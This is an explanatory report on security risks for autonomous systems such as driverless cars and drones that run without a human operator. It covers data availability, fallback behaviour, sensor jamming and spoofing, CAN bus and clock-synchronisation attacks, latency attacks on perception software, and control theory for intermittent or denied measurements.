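# Data availability and systems interaction as security risks in autonomous systems without human oversight

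## What changes for security when no human can step in?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in situations nobody scripted. Examples include driverless cars, drones, some of the software that runs cloud data centres, and AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by calling software tools in repeated steps. All of them need data to keep arriving, and most depend on automated systems that others built and run. When the data stops or one of those other systems behaves incorrectly, the operator of a conventional machine can usually step in. An autonomous system may have no operator, or none who can act in time, and an attacker can exploit that.

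### Automation, autonomy and the loop

An automated system follows preset responses. An autonomous system, according to Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues in *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, makes independent decisions and so adapts to changes that its designers did not foresee. *Security Challenges in Autonomous Systems Design* (Hamad and Steinhorst, 2023) applies the same distinction to defence. An automated response to a cyberattack is a programmed reaction triggered by every alarm from a detector, whereas in an autonomous response the system itself works out what to do.

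Both papers survey open problems and report no experiments of their own, so their claims are informed judgement. Both cover only cyber-physical systems (computers and networks that sense and control physical equipment), with the driverless car as the main example. Their conclusions may not apply to software that doesn't control physical equipment.

How far a person takes part is a separate matter, usually described in terms from military and engineering debates about "the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines a person in the loop as someone who takes a direct part in the process, for instance by approving each action. A person on the loop watches an otherwise automated process and can override it. When people are out of the loop, they take no part in the process.

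DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop", because which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. In DiNapoli's example, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it covers all of driving, since the driver steers and switches the system on and off, but is on the loop if it covers only the control of speed and distance. *Principles into Practice*, from the Centre for Military Ethics, gives a similar warning.

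For security, a narrower test works better: can a person, with the information and time at hand, change what the system does before harm follows? A supervisor with an override button and half a second's warning is on the loop on paper and out of it in practice. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on fully driverless vehicles, gives a sense of the timescales. It puts steering corrections in the range of milliseconds and choices such as overtaking in the range of seconds. It also allows for remote assistance, in which somebody outside the vehicle may ask it to stop, or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes while standing still, but may not drive it. So a car whose company staffs a remote centre round the clock still has nobody who can steer it out of trouble. (These are the terms of the original text. An amendment of 2026 adapted several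 definitions to a UN framework, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law.)

### Two meanings of data availability

The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* divides information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means respecting authorised limits on who may see information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means "timely and reliable access to and use of information".

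A car's satellite position data can be compromised in all of these ways. A stranger who reads the car's location history breaches confidentiality. Spoofing replaces the real signal with a false one, which attacks integrity. Jamming blocks the signal with interference, which attacks availability.

Timely access is an important part of availability. One definition in *availability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, requires access "within an acceptable period of time". That period might be a minute for an office worker opening a file, but for a car holding its lane, a complete and correct message that arrives half a second late may be as useless as one that never arrives. Denial of service (DoS) therefore covers delaying data as well as blocking it.

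A system's *run-time data availability* is whether the data it needs arrives complete and on time while it operates. Hamad and colleagues raise this concern about driverless vehicles, writing that their real-time data is highly susceptible to spoofing and DoS attacks, which could distort decisions and cause accidents. They give no case or measurement to support this.

Hamad and Steinhorst's section on "security-related data availability" is about the supply of attack datasets, not outages. Engineers need recorded or simulated attacks to train an intrusion detection system, which is software that looks for signs of an attack in a system's data or traffic, but such data is scarce. If a detector trained on too few attacks misses one, a system without an operator may have nobody else to notice it.

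### What an operator does when something fails

When a system fails, an operator has to notice the failure, diagnose it, improvise a way through it and repair it. For example, a car might lose its satellite positioning signal while travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway.

Losing satellite positioning is a minor problem when a human is driving. The driver notices that the arrow on the map has frozen and looks outside for the cause. A tunnel would explain the lost signal, while open sky suggests a broken receiver or someone nearby with a jammer. The driver then follows road signs and keeps to the lane by eye. Repair comes last and may take days, with the driver restarting the unit, visiting a garage and perhaps complaining to the manufacturer. The driver can do all this even if nobody foresaw the failure.

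Without a driver, engineers have to build all four in advance.

The EU regulation does not clearly require a car to notice when its satellite signal is jammed. It requires the system to diagnose its own faults and failures, where a fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure is the end of a component's intended behaviour. But a jammed receiver may have no fault, and a self-test of the hardware would pass. The car must also recognise when it leaves its permitted operating conditions. A manufacturer could include satellite reception among these, though the regulation's own list (rain, fog, light, time of day, lane markings, road category, geographical area) does not include radio signals. A separate section on cybersecurity requires protection from unauthorised access. Jamming does not involve gaining access, so that wording does not obviously cover it, although the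 UN regulation behind the clause may.

Diagnosis matters because the right response to a lost signal depends on the cause. The signal returns by itself after a tunnel, but a broken receiver does not recover, and jamming may be the first step of a more serious attack. The risk also depends on the situation. Hamad and Steinhorst point out that a compromised GPS receiver should be rated differently in a parked car than in a car on a highway. Designers mostly assess such risks before the system goes into service, when they cannot know which situation it will be in.

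Established industries rely on human improvisation more than their paperwork suggests. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) note in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of US workshops, that certification is complicated and costly even for civil aircraft and nuclear plants. In both cases, operators can tightly restrict the environment and humans handle exceptional situations, neither of which is true of a driverless car on a public road.

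Hamad and Steinhorst doubt that a security operations centre, where experts monitor many systems remotely, can react quickly enough to substitute for repair. The connection to the centre may be down, possibly because of the attack itself. A large fleet sends more data than the centre can process promptly, and dealing with an incident sometimes takes days or weeks, even when the compromised component is critical. They want each vehicle to respond to attacks autonomously and the centre to monitor the fleet as a whole.

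### Fallback and the minimal risk condition

In practice, engineers mostly build a *fallback*, which is what a system does when it can no longer carry on normally. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, a European reference entry, defines it as something either the user or the driving system can perform. With no driver on board, only the system can perform it.

A car's fallback is meant to bring it to a *minimal risk condition*, which the EU regulation defines as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car brakes to a standstill in the safest possible place, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Braking at that rate from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds and just under 100 metres, so the car still needs usable data for several seconds after it starts to brake. It may leave the stopped state only after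 its own checks, or an operator, confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous, and the range of permitted endings supports this. In its summary of draft UN guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. How safe each option is depends on the place and the traffic.

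A fallback replaces the operator's improvisation with one prepared response, and it works only if something else has already noticed and diagnosed the problem. When ISO (2024), the international standards body, set minimum requirements for the fallback manoeuvre, it left out how the system detects failures and how it decides to begin. Its stated reason is that many different cases can trigger the manoeuvre and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. Yet according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 require a level of safety at least equivalent to that of a competent human driver, who does all four jobs.

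### How a tolerable fault becomes a security problem

If someone jams the satellite signal along a motorway, human drivers lose their maps but drive on, so the jammer gains little. A driverless car that depends on the signal always responds to losing it with the fallback its designers chose. If that fallback is to stop, the jammer can decide where and when the car stops without breaking into any system.

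This problem gets worse as fleets grow, because cars running the same software tend to react to the same surprise in the same way and at the same moment, whereas human drivers' reactions vary. There is also nobody on board to notice an odd pattern, such as a third stop at the same junction in one week.

Topcu and colleagues define a secure system as one that behaves as designed and implemented even when under attack. The jammed car meets this definition because it stops exactly as designed. The definition works well enough when an operator can make up for gaps in the design. Without an operator, the design itself has to include the right response to an attack, so behaving as designed is little evidence that a system is secure.

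Removing the human operator may, on balance, improve security against some attacks, because operators are slow, they tire, and attackers can deceive them. Topcu and colleagues also observe that coordination between a system and its operator may itself introduce new sources of failure. But removing the operator also removes the one component that could respond to an attack nobody had thought of.

### Layers, and systems made of systems

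A driverless taxi is part of a *system of systems*, a set of separately built and run systems that depend on one another. Hamad and colleagues describe a system made up of the vehicle, a cloud backend, depots and a booking platform, with several companies in charge and no clear division of responsibility. The vehicle is itself a composite, often an older model with a self-driving computer added.

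They sort the security problems by the five layers in their diagram, and a further section adds collaboration between autonomous systems. The right-hand column below applies the layers to the car that loses its position.

| Layer | What it contains | How the position could go missing (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sensors and radio signals | A jammer drowns out the satellites |
| Network | Links between the car's computers | A flood of traffic delays position messages |
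| Software and platform | Programs, updates, trust between suppliers | A faulty update stops the positioning program |
| Data | Stored and transmitted records | Somebody deletes the map that gives the position its meaning |
| System of systems | Vehicle, cloud, depots, booking platform | The cloud service that supplies the maps goes down |
| Collaboration | Vehicles that share what they sense | Nearby cars stop sending reports, or send false ones |

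All six look alike to a passenger, but each needs a different remedy, often from a different company. Hamad and colleagues add that a breach in one subsystem can cascade through the rest. A *cascading failure* is one that causes failures in the systems that depend on it. In a *common-cause failure*, one event disables several backups that were supposed to be independent, as when a single power cut shuts down both a car's cloud service and the mobile network it would use to call for help.

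### What accidents can tell us about attacks

Most of the large documented failures of automated systems were accidents or have no published cause. They still count as evidence, because availability does not depend on motive. The U.S. Code defines availability without reference to cause, whereas its definition of a security "incident" depends largely on whether somebody acted without lawful authority or broke a rule. A cut cable and a jammer can deprive a car of the same data, and the car will respond in much the same way. An accident therefore shows what happens once the data is gone, but not whether an attacker could cause that loss or what resources the attack would require.

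Judging the risk of an attack by the damage from an accident can overstate that risk. A supplier's faulty update may disable every machine it reaches, but the supplier was already authorized to install it. An outsider would first have to steal that access, which may be harder than causing the damage.

It can also understate the danger, because attacks, unlike accidents, are not random. Suppose a car has two independent position sensors, each out of action for one hour in 10,000. Both will be out by chance for one hour in 100 million, but an attacker who can reach both can disable them at the same time. Safety targets have the same problem. The EU regulation gives an indicative figure, based on accident data, of one death per ten million hours of operation. Such a rate describes hazards that occur at a steady frequency, and nobody can say how often an attacker will act.

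The absence of known breaches does not prove that a system is secure. Hamad and colleagues draw this lesson from a leak at the Volkswagen Group, made public in the last days of 2024, which exposed personal and location data of around 800,000 customers. A whistleblower reported it to *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a group of ethical hackers, and nobody knows who, if anyone, had found the data earlier. The lesson applies only partly to lost data, because a car that stops in traffic is easier to notice than a theft of copied files. The cause of the stop is easier to hide, since a jammed receiver and a broken one look the same to a bystander.

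Topcu and colleagues list three deliberate attacks on physical equipment: the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear enrichment plant in 2010, the attack on Ukraine's power distribution in 2015, and Car Shark, which took control of a car in 2010. They class all three targets as conventional systems. The cases show that attackers can get in, but not what would have happened with nobody there to respond.

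## How does an autonomous system lose the data it needs?

Before a driverless car can brake for a pedestrian, a sensor has to receive light or laser pulses and turn them into measurements, and a network inside the car has to carry those measurements to a computer. Perception software then works out what is on the road, and planning software decides how to respond. Satellites, stored maps and cloud services supply more data. An attacker can interrupt this chain at any point, and the later stages often keep running on whatever data they still receive.

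### Missing, partial and stale data

Data is *missing* when nothing arrives, for example because a camera's cable has come loose. It is *partial* when only some of it arrives, for example when a laser scan of the road lacks the points for a pedestrian. *Stale* data is complete and was correct when measured, but the world has changed since.

Missing data is usually the easiest to notice, because a program can raise an alarm when an expected message doesn't arrive. A partial scan may look exactly like a scan of an empty road. Stale data passes every check of its content, so the receiver also has to check how old it is.

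The usual measure of staleness is the *age of information*, or how long ago the newest received data was produced. If a sensor produced that data at time u, its age at time t is t − u. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) suggest age of information as one measure for software that processes a continuous stream of images.

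Suppose a roadside camera sends a car the position of the vehicle ahead every 100 milliseconds (ms), and each message takes 30 ms to arrive. The car's latest position data is 30 ms old when a message arrives and 130 ms old just before the next one. If one message is lost, the data gets as old as 230 ms. At 100 km/h the vehicle ahead travels 3.6 metres in 130 ms and 6.4 metres in 230 ms, so its reported position is wrong by that much unless the car predicts the movement.

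Delay is the time a message takes to arrive, while age is the time since the newest message received was sent. In this example, every message that arrives took 30 ms, even when another goes missing, so only the age shows the gap. If an attacker holds every message back by half a second, the car still receives ten messages a second, in order and unaltered. Counting messages would not expose the attack, but measuring their age would, because it never falls below 530 ms.

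### Blinded sensors

A LiDAR sensor measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. It combines many of these measurements into a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. A laser stronger than the echoes can overwrite them and make points disappear from the cloud.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested LiDAR spoofing on a private road. Their roadside equipment tracked a LiDAR on the roof of an approaching car from up to 110 metres away and aimed lasers at it, while a pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The car made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. At every speed, detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, it detected the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the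 time at the same distances. They give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time.

The results are less clear for a LiDAR that marks its own pulses so that it can recognise the echoes. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian every time at 40 to 70 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. At that shorter distance, the detection software also missed the pedestrian about half the time without an attack, so the attack may have had no effect there.

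No self-driving software controlled the car in these runs. In a separate night-time trial, a small vehicle drove itself at up to 5 km/h using Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to carrying out the attack on public roads, though they note that the equipment is expensive and that commercial robotaxis may have countermeasures.

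Electromagnetic interference can shut a LiDAR down completely. Manufacturers build in self-checks, partly because a stuck motor could hold the laser on one spot and injure someone's eyes, and the LiDAR switches itself off if it detects a severe fault. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) directed electromagnetic interference at five commercial LiDARs. The interference distorted distances, erased points or created false ones, depending on which part of the device it affected. It also triggered the protective shutdown in two popular models. They stayed off after the interference stopped, until someone restarted them by hand, and a driverless car has nobody on board to do that.

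Many cameras merge several exposures of different lengths into one picture so that bright and dark areas both stay visible. This works only if the lighting stays steady between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, pointed a pulsing lamp at seven cameras and compared the images with those taken under steady light of matching strength. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and on a Wyze security camera about a third were. The Wyze camera switched to its low-visibility mode in all ten trials with the pulsing lamp and in none of the trials with steady or randomly flashing light.

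Several of the other cameras produced brighter pictures instead. One camera that did not merge exposures still lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, so merging cannot fully explain the loss.

Another test used a parked car with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and placed the lamp three metres directly in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and the display showed neither a clear path nor a blocked one. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and nearly vanished in daylight, so the lamp is a poor way to attack a car at motorway speed.

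A spare sensor of the same kind offers little protection here, because two identical LiDARs are likely to fail under the same interference. Combining a LiDAR with a camera makes an attack harder because the attacker must defeat both, but Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) note in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* that such combinations still struggle against coordinated attacks.

### Jammed satellite navigation

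Researchers carried out all of the sensor attacks above in tests, but satellite navigation has a long record of interference in ordinary use. The signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are extremely faint when they arrive, so a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. That is about 1,700 a month. The article also cites a separate working group's estimate that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. One figure counts events and the other counts flights, so they cannot be added or compared, and neither measures how often a crew lost data it needed.

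Interference continued through 2026. On 9 November it affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*). Earlier in the year, during the Iran war, interference of uncertain origin distorted ships' reported positions near the Strait of Hormuz, making many ships appear to be on land. False positions like these can be more dangerous than having no position data, because nothing seems to be missing.

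Some of the interference is deliberate. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), describes several cyberattacks over the years, including spoofing and jamming, that delayed flights and put airport safety at risk. It concludes that the Federal Aviation Administration has more to do.

In other cases, deliberate jamming disrupts aircraft that were not the target. In May 2026, a medical evacuation plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night, killing all four people on board. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a nearby military jamming exercise had knocked out the plane's GPS. US accident investigators are still examining what part the jamming played, so it is not yet clear whether losing GPS caused the crash.

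Nearly all of these figures concern aircraft and ships with crews. Airline pilots have checklists for the loss of satellite navigation and can switch to other methods. The figures therefore indicate roughly how often an autonomous aircraft would encounter interference on the same routes, but not how well it would cope.

Airliners broadcast their satellite-derived positions to one another and to controllers, so when one airliner's receiver is jammed, other aircraft and controllers can lose its position too. Receivers that use several frequency bands can keep working if the jammer covers only some of those bands.

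Manufacturers are still collecting evidence of how interference affects their equipment. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs the symptoms of interference on Boeing aircraft and each aircraft's location at the time. An autonomous aircraft would need to recognise those symptoms in flight.

### Flooded networks and the bus-off state

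A working sensor is no use if its messages cannot reach the computer that needs them. In the simplified car network that Hamad and colleagues describe, a central computer connects by Ethernet to a controller for each zone of the car. The zone controllers use Ethernet or a Controller Area Network (CAN), a shared line dating from the 1980s, to connect to the small computers that run individual parts, such as the engine.

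Only one component can send on a CAN line at a time. When several start together, the message with the highest priority goes first and the others wait. CAN has no way to check who sent a message, so a component under an attacker's control can keep every other component waiting by sending top-priority messages without pause, an attack called *flooding*.

The *bus-off* state comes from a safety feature meant to stop a defective component from garbling other components' messages. Each component keeps a count of its own transmission errors, which rises by 8 when a transmission fails and falls by 1 when one succeeds. When the count passes 255, the component disconnects itself from the line. Starting from zero, this takes 32 failures in a row. A component also drifts towards the limit if more than one in nine of its transmissions fail, because it takes eight successes to cancel one failure.

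This rule works well against accidental faults, but an attacker who can make a healthy component's transmissions fail can use it to disconnect that component. Kyong-Tak Cho and Kang Shin described this bus-off attack in their 2016 paper *Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable* and demonstrated it on a prototype network and two real vehicles. The attacker must already control another component on the same line. To the rest of the car, the disconnected component looks much like one with a broken wire.

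Carmakers can add authentication to CAN with SecOC or one of the other protocols that Hamad and colleagues discuss. Authentication helps protect integrity by letting a receiver reject forged commands. It does not clear a line that a flood of messages is occupying or change the error count, which the CAN hardware keeps at a lower level. Dividing the car into zones probably helps more, because a flood on one line need not reach the others unless a zone controller passes it on.

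### Authentic messages that arrive late

Delays can cause harm even when every message arrives. Cars, factories and power grids often use the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) to synchronize their computers' clocks to a reference clock on one computer. That computer sends a message to a second computer, which later sends one back, and they record when each message is sent and received. The table shows an exchange between clocks that already agree, over a connection that takes 1 ms in each direction. The last column shows the same exchange when an attacker delays the first message by 20 ms.

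| Event | Whose clock | Undisturbed | First message held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1: reference sends first message | Reference | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| t2: second computer receives it | Second computer | 1 ms | 21 ms |
| t3: second computer sends a message back | Second computer | 5 ms | 25 ms |
| t4: reference receives it | Reference | 6 ms | 26 ms |
| Computed clock offset | | 0 ms | 10 ms |

The second computer calculates how far its clock is ahead of the reference as

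offset = [(t2 − t1) − (t4 − t3)] / 2

The formula assumes that messages take equally long in both directions, so that the travel times cancel out and only the clock error remains. A one-way delay of d adds d to the first bracket and nothing to the second, which shifts the computed offset by d/2. Here the second computer calculates that its clock is 10 ms fast and sets it back, although the clock was correct.

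If the attacker keeps delaying the same kind of message by 20 ms, the error remains. In the next exchange both differences are 11 ms, so the computed offset is zero and the clocks seem to agree. The only sign of the attack is that the calculated travel time is now 11 ms instead of 1 ms. A smaller delay would increase the travel time by less.

Encryption and signatures do not prevent delay attacks. They stop outsiders from reading a message and prove who wrote it and that nobody has altered it, but an attacker can delay a message without breaking any of these protections. Hamad and Steinhorst make this point about IPsec and MACsec, two protocols that designers use to secure the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), and treat delay attacks as an unsolved problem. They cite research on the attack but no case of anyone using it against a vehicle.

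A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 centimetres in 10 ms, so a 10 ms clock error can make the car misplace an object when it combines readings from two sensors. PTP normally keeps clocks much closer together than a millisecond, so far shorter delays can matter in systems that rely on its full precision. The attack also interferes with the check for stale data. A receiver calculates a message's age by subtracting the message's timestamp from the current time. If the receiver's clock is 10 ms behind, messages from correctly timed computers look 10 ms newer than they are.

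### Perception software that answers too late

Data can also become stale inside the computer that processes it. A *latency attack* gives software an input that takes unusually long to process. Ordinary denial of service relies on volume, but a latency attack may need only a single image of normal size, so filters that count requests would not detect it. The software's output may still be correct, and Gu and colleagues note in their survey that a monitor that checks only accuracy may therefore miss the attack.

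Many object detectors draw several boxes around each object, then compare them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, so an attacker can slow the detector by making it propose boxes where there are no objects. One attack in the survey, Groundswell, raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 and the processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, past the 30 ms limit its developers had set. At that setting, the detector also lost 82% of the real objects. A subtler setting preserved 64% of the objects, but processing took 24.0 ms, within the limit.

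Some newer detectors do not need to remove duplicates, and their running time hardly varies with the image. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *TrackFlood* that an attack on these detectors instead slows the tracker, the program that runs next. The tracker follows objects from one frame to the next by comparing every new detection with every object it is already following. If it is following ten objects, seven detections require 70 comparisons and 40 detections require 400. Phantom objects also stay in the tracker's memory for a while, which adds work in later frames.

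The researchers tested three detectors and four families of trackers on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots and vehicles. The main test used 593 frames of real driving footage that were not used to prepare the attack. The attack added a fixed pattern that changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to see. With the tracker ByteTrack, total processing time rose by 9% to 47%, depending on the detector, but no frame missed the 33 ms deadline for video at 30 frames a second. In a stress test with changes of up to 32 levels, a different tracker took 13.5 times as long as usual and missed the deadline on every frame.

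The difference comes mainly from *slack*, the time left between finishing a job and its deadline. Even in the ByteTrack combination that slowed by 47%, 99% of frames were ready within about 10 ms, leaving about 23 ms of slack. A designer who fills that time with other work to save on hardware loses the protection. The attacker in these tests knew the detector and could alter the image between the camera and the software. Someone with that much access may have simpler ways to disrupt the system.

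Limiting the number of detections that the tracker accepts reduces the delay but leaves the tracker with incomplete data. For one detector, a limit of ten per frame cut the slowdown from 8% to 1%, but it also discarded 58% of the detections in footage that had not been attacked. Some of the discarded detections may be real pedestrians or cars.

Attacks that work without access to the car's computer would be a greater concern. The survey describes DetStorm, which projects light into the scene and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 225 metres. It also describes EVADE, a study by Monteuuis and colleagues that tested four published latency attacks on 15 detectors and seven types of hardware. Those attacks did not transfer between detector versions or sizes, and each of three defences removed their effect on the number of boxes. The four attacks did not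 include DetStorm or TrackFlood. On this evidence, latency attacks are a weakness in particular systems, but an attacker is unlikely to be able to use them against an arbitrary passing car.

### Lost links to the cloud

Some of the data an autonomous car needs comes from outside the car. Modern vehicles exchange software and data with clouds owned by the manufacturer and its suppliers, and a robotaxi also depends on a link to remote assistance. That link can be broken by a dead spot in mobile coverage, a jammer, an outage at the cloud provider or a denial-of-service attack on its servers.

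The effect of a lost connection on a self-driving car depends on whether the car can store the data it needs. It can keep driving for some time with a saved map, although the map gradually becomes outdated as roadworks begin and lanes close. The car still needs a connection to get help from a remote assistant, because it cannot store answers to questions that have not come up yet.

The car also needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost. Suppose the cloud sends a signal every second and the car treats the link as lost after three fail to arrive. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 83 metres in that time while still relying on a service it may not be able to reach. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but make the car react to brief gaps in coverage that would have ended on their own. A roadside jammer cuts the link only for cars within its range, while an outage at the provider affects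 every car that uses the service.

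## How long can a system stay in control without fresh data?

A hovering drone needs fresh data because a slight tilt pushes it sideways and the error grows until something corrects it, whereas a parked car can go without data indefinitely. Control engineers call systems like the drone *unstable*. How long an unstable system can stay in control without fresh measurements depends mostly on how fast its errors grow and how the gaps in the data are spread over time.

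### Measurements lost at random

Suppose a computer tracks one quantity, such as a drone's tilt, and receives a measurement at regular steps. Each time a measurement fails to arrive, the error in its estimate grows by a factor of a. With a = 1.1, the error doubles in about seven steps, and with a = 1.5, in fewer than two.

To keep the algebra short, assume that every measurement that arrives resets the squared error to the same value, W, and ignore new disturbances. After j missed measurements in a row, the squared error is a²ʲW. If each measurement arrives with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that exactly j have gone missing since the last arrival is p(1 − p)ʲ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all j gives the average squared error:

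pW × [1 + a²(1 − p) + (a²(1 − p))² + …]

Each term is the previous one times a²(1 − p), so the sum is finite only if a²(1 − p) is less than 1. That means

p > 1 − 1/a²

The *critical arrival probability* is therefore about 0.17 for a = 1.1 and about 0.56 for a = 1.5. At or below this probability, long runs of lost measurements are still rare, but as a run gets longer, the error it causes grows at least as fast as its probability shrinks. New disturbances increase the average but don't change the critical probability.

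Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues proved in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004) that such a threshold exists. The Kalman filter is a standard method of combining predictions with noisy measurements. For systems with several quantities, they could usually give only upper and lower bounds on the threshold. Mo and Sinopoli found the exact value for most of these systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010). The formula is the same, except that *a* is the growth factor of the fastest-growing component. The formula does not include sensor noise, so a more precise sensor does not lower the threshold.

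The simple formula underestimates how much data some systems need. In one of Mo and Sinopoli's examples, two quantities double at every step, one also flips its sign, and the only sensor measures their sum. One reading cannot separate the two, and neither can two readings an even number of steps apart. For a growth factor of 2, the simple formula gives a threshold of 0.75, whereas their formula for this kind of system gives about 0.94.

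Sending measurements more often lowers the threshold because a is the growth per step, and shorter steps allow less growth. If a system has a = 1.5 at ten measurements a second, doubling the rate to twenty reduces a to about 1.22 and the threshold from 0.56 to 0.33, provided the losses remain independent.

### What a bounded average leaves out

When the arrival rate is above the threshold, the average squared error is finite but can still be very large. With a = 1.5, the formula above gives an average of 1.2W when 90% of measurements arrive, 6W at 60% and 56W at 56%.

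The threshold also depends on how one measures error. Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, repeated the calculation for the average size of the error instead of its square and obtained 1 − 1/a, which is 0.09 for a = 1.1 and 0.33 for a = 1.5. Squaring gives rare, large errors more weight. If 40% of measurements arrive and a = 1.5, the average error is bounded but the average squared error is not. Other reasonable measures give different thresholds, or none, so Censi doubts that a system's behaviour changes at the critical value.

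For a vehicle, a more useful measure is probably how often the error exceeds what the road or airspace allows. With a = 1.5 and 60% of measurements arriving, at least the last six are missing about 0.4% of the time, and by then the error has grown more than elevenfold.

A threshold of zero does not guarantee that a system stays in control either. A drone without satellite positioning can estimate its position from its motion sensors by *dead reckoning*. If its accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the estimate is off by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. This error grows with the square of time rather than by a constant factor per step, so its average stays bounded whenever the probability of fresh data arriving is above zero. Yet *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that dead reckoning on small drones is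 useful for only seconds or minutes, depending on the quality of the sensors.

### An attacker who chooses when to block

When messages are lost independently, long runs of losses are rare. If a link carries ten messages a second and loses 20% of them at random, the chance of losing any particular run of 20 messages, which is two seconds of data, is about one in 100 trillion. But a jammer that is active for 20% of an hour can block every message for twelve minutes straight. De Persis and Tesi therefore rejected random-loss statistics for denial of service in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2013), because they do not capture how an intelligent opponent behaves.

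Their model makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy and limits only the total time under attack. A later version, from 2015, also limits how often attacks begin. In any period of length L, the attacker must keep to two limits:

- blocked time ≤ κ + L/T
- number of attacks begun ≤ η + L/τ_D

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Δ | Time between attempts to send a measurement |
| T | Sets the long-run share of time blocked, at most 1/T |
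| κ | Extra blocked time allowed in a short period |
| τ_D | Shortest average time between the starts of attacks, in the long run |
| η | Extra attacks allowed in a short period |

Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, designed a controller that keeps a linear system stable under every attack within these limits, as long as

1/T + Δ/τ_D < 1

The first term is the share of time that the attacker blocks. The second accounts for attacks that disrupt communication for longer than they last. A microsecond pulse at the right moment can destroy a message, and the next attempt may be up to Δ away.

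At or above the limit of 1, no controller can guarantee stability against every permitted attack, because some permitted attacks block every message. Feng and Tesi give two examples. If T = 1, the attacker may jam continuously. If τ_D = Δ, the attacker may send a very short pulse at each transmission attempt, which blocks every message even though the jammer is rarely on. An unstable system that never receives a measurement cannot correct its errors, whatever software it runs. The system may still survive other attacks above the limit, such as badly timed ones.

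### The longest gap

The same limits show how long the controller may have to wait. Feng and Tesi lengthen each attack by Δ, to cover the wait for the next attempt. In a period of length L that begins with an attack, the lengthened attacks fill at most

κ + L/T + Δ(η + L/τ_D)

If this is less than L, some free time is left over and at least one message gets through. Setting it equal to L and solving gives the longest possible wait from the start of an attack, which they call Q:

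Q = (κ + ηΔ) / (1 − 1/T − Δ/τ_D)

The last successful message may have arrived up to Δ before the attack began, so the longest gap between successful messages is Q + Δ.

For a car that receives a measurement every 0.1 seconds, with κ = 0.2 seconds and η = 1, the numerator is 0.3 seconds. The table's last column gives the distance the car covers during the gap at 30 m/s (108 km/h).

| Attack | 1/T + Δ/τ_D | Longest gap | Distance |
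|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4, τ_D = 0.5 s | 0.45 | 0.65 s | 19 m |
| T = 1.25, τ_D = 1 s | 0.90 | 3.1 s | 93 m |

The longest gap grows sharply as the sum approaches 1. If the second attacker can start an attack every 0.67 seconds instead of every second, the sum rises only to 0.95, but the longest gap nearly doubles to 6.1 seconds, or 183 metres. The defender can cut the 3.1-second gap to 1.7 seconds by sending twice as often, which halves Δ to 0.05 seconds, but no transmission rate helps against a jammer that never stops.

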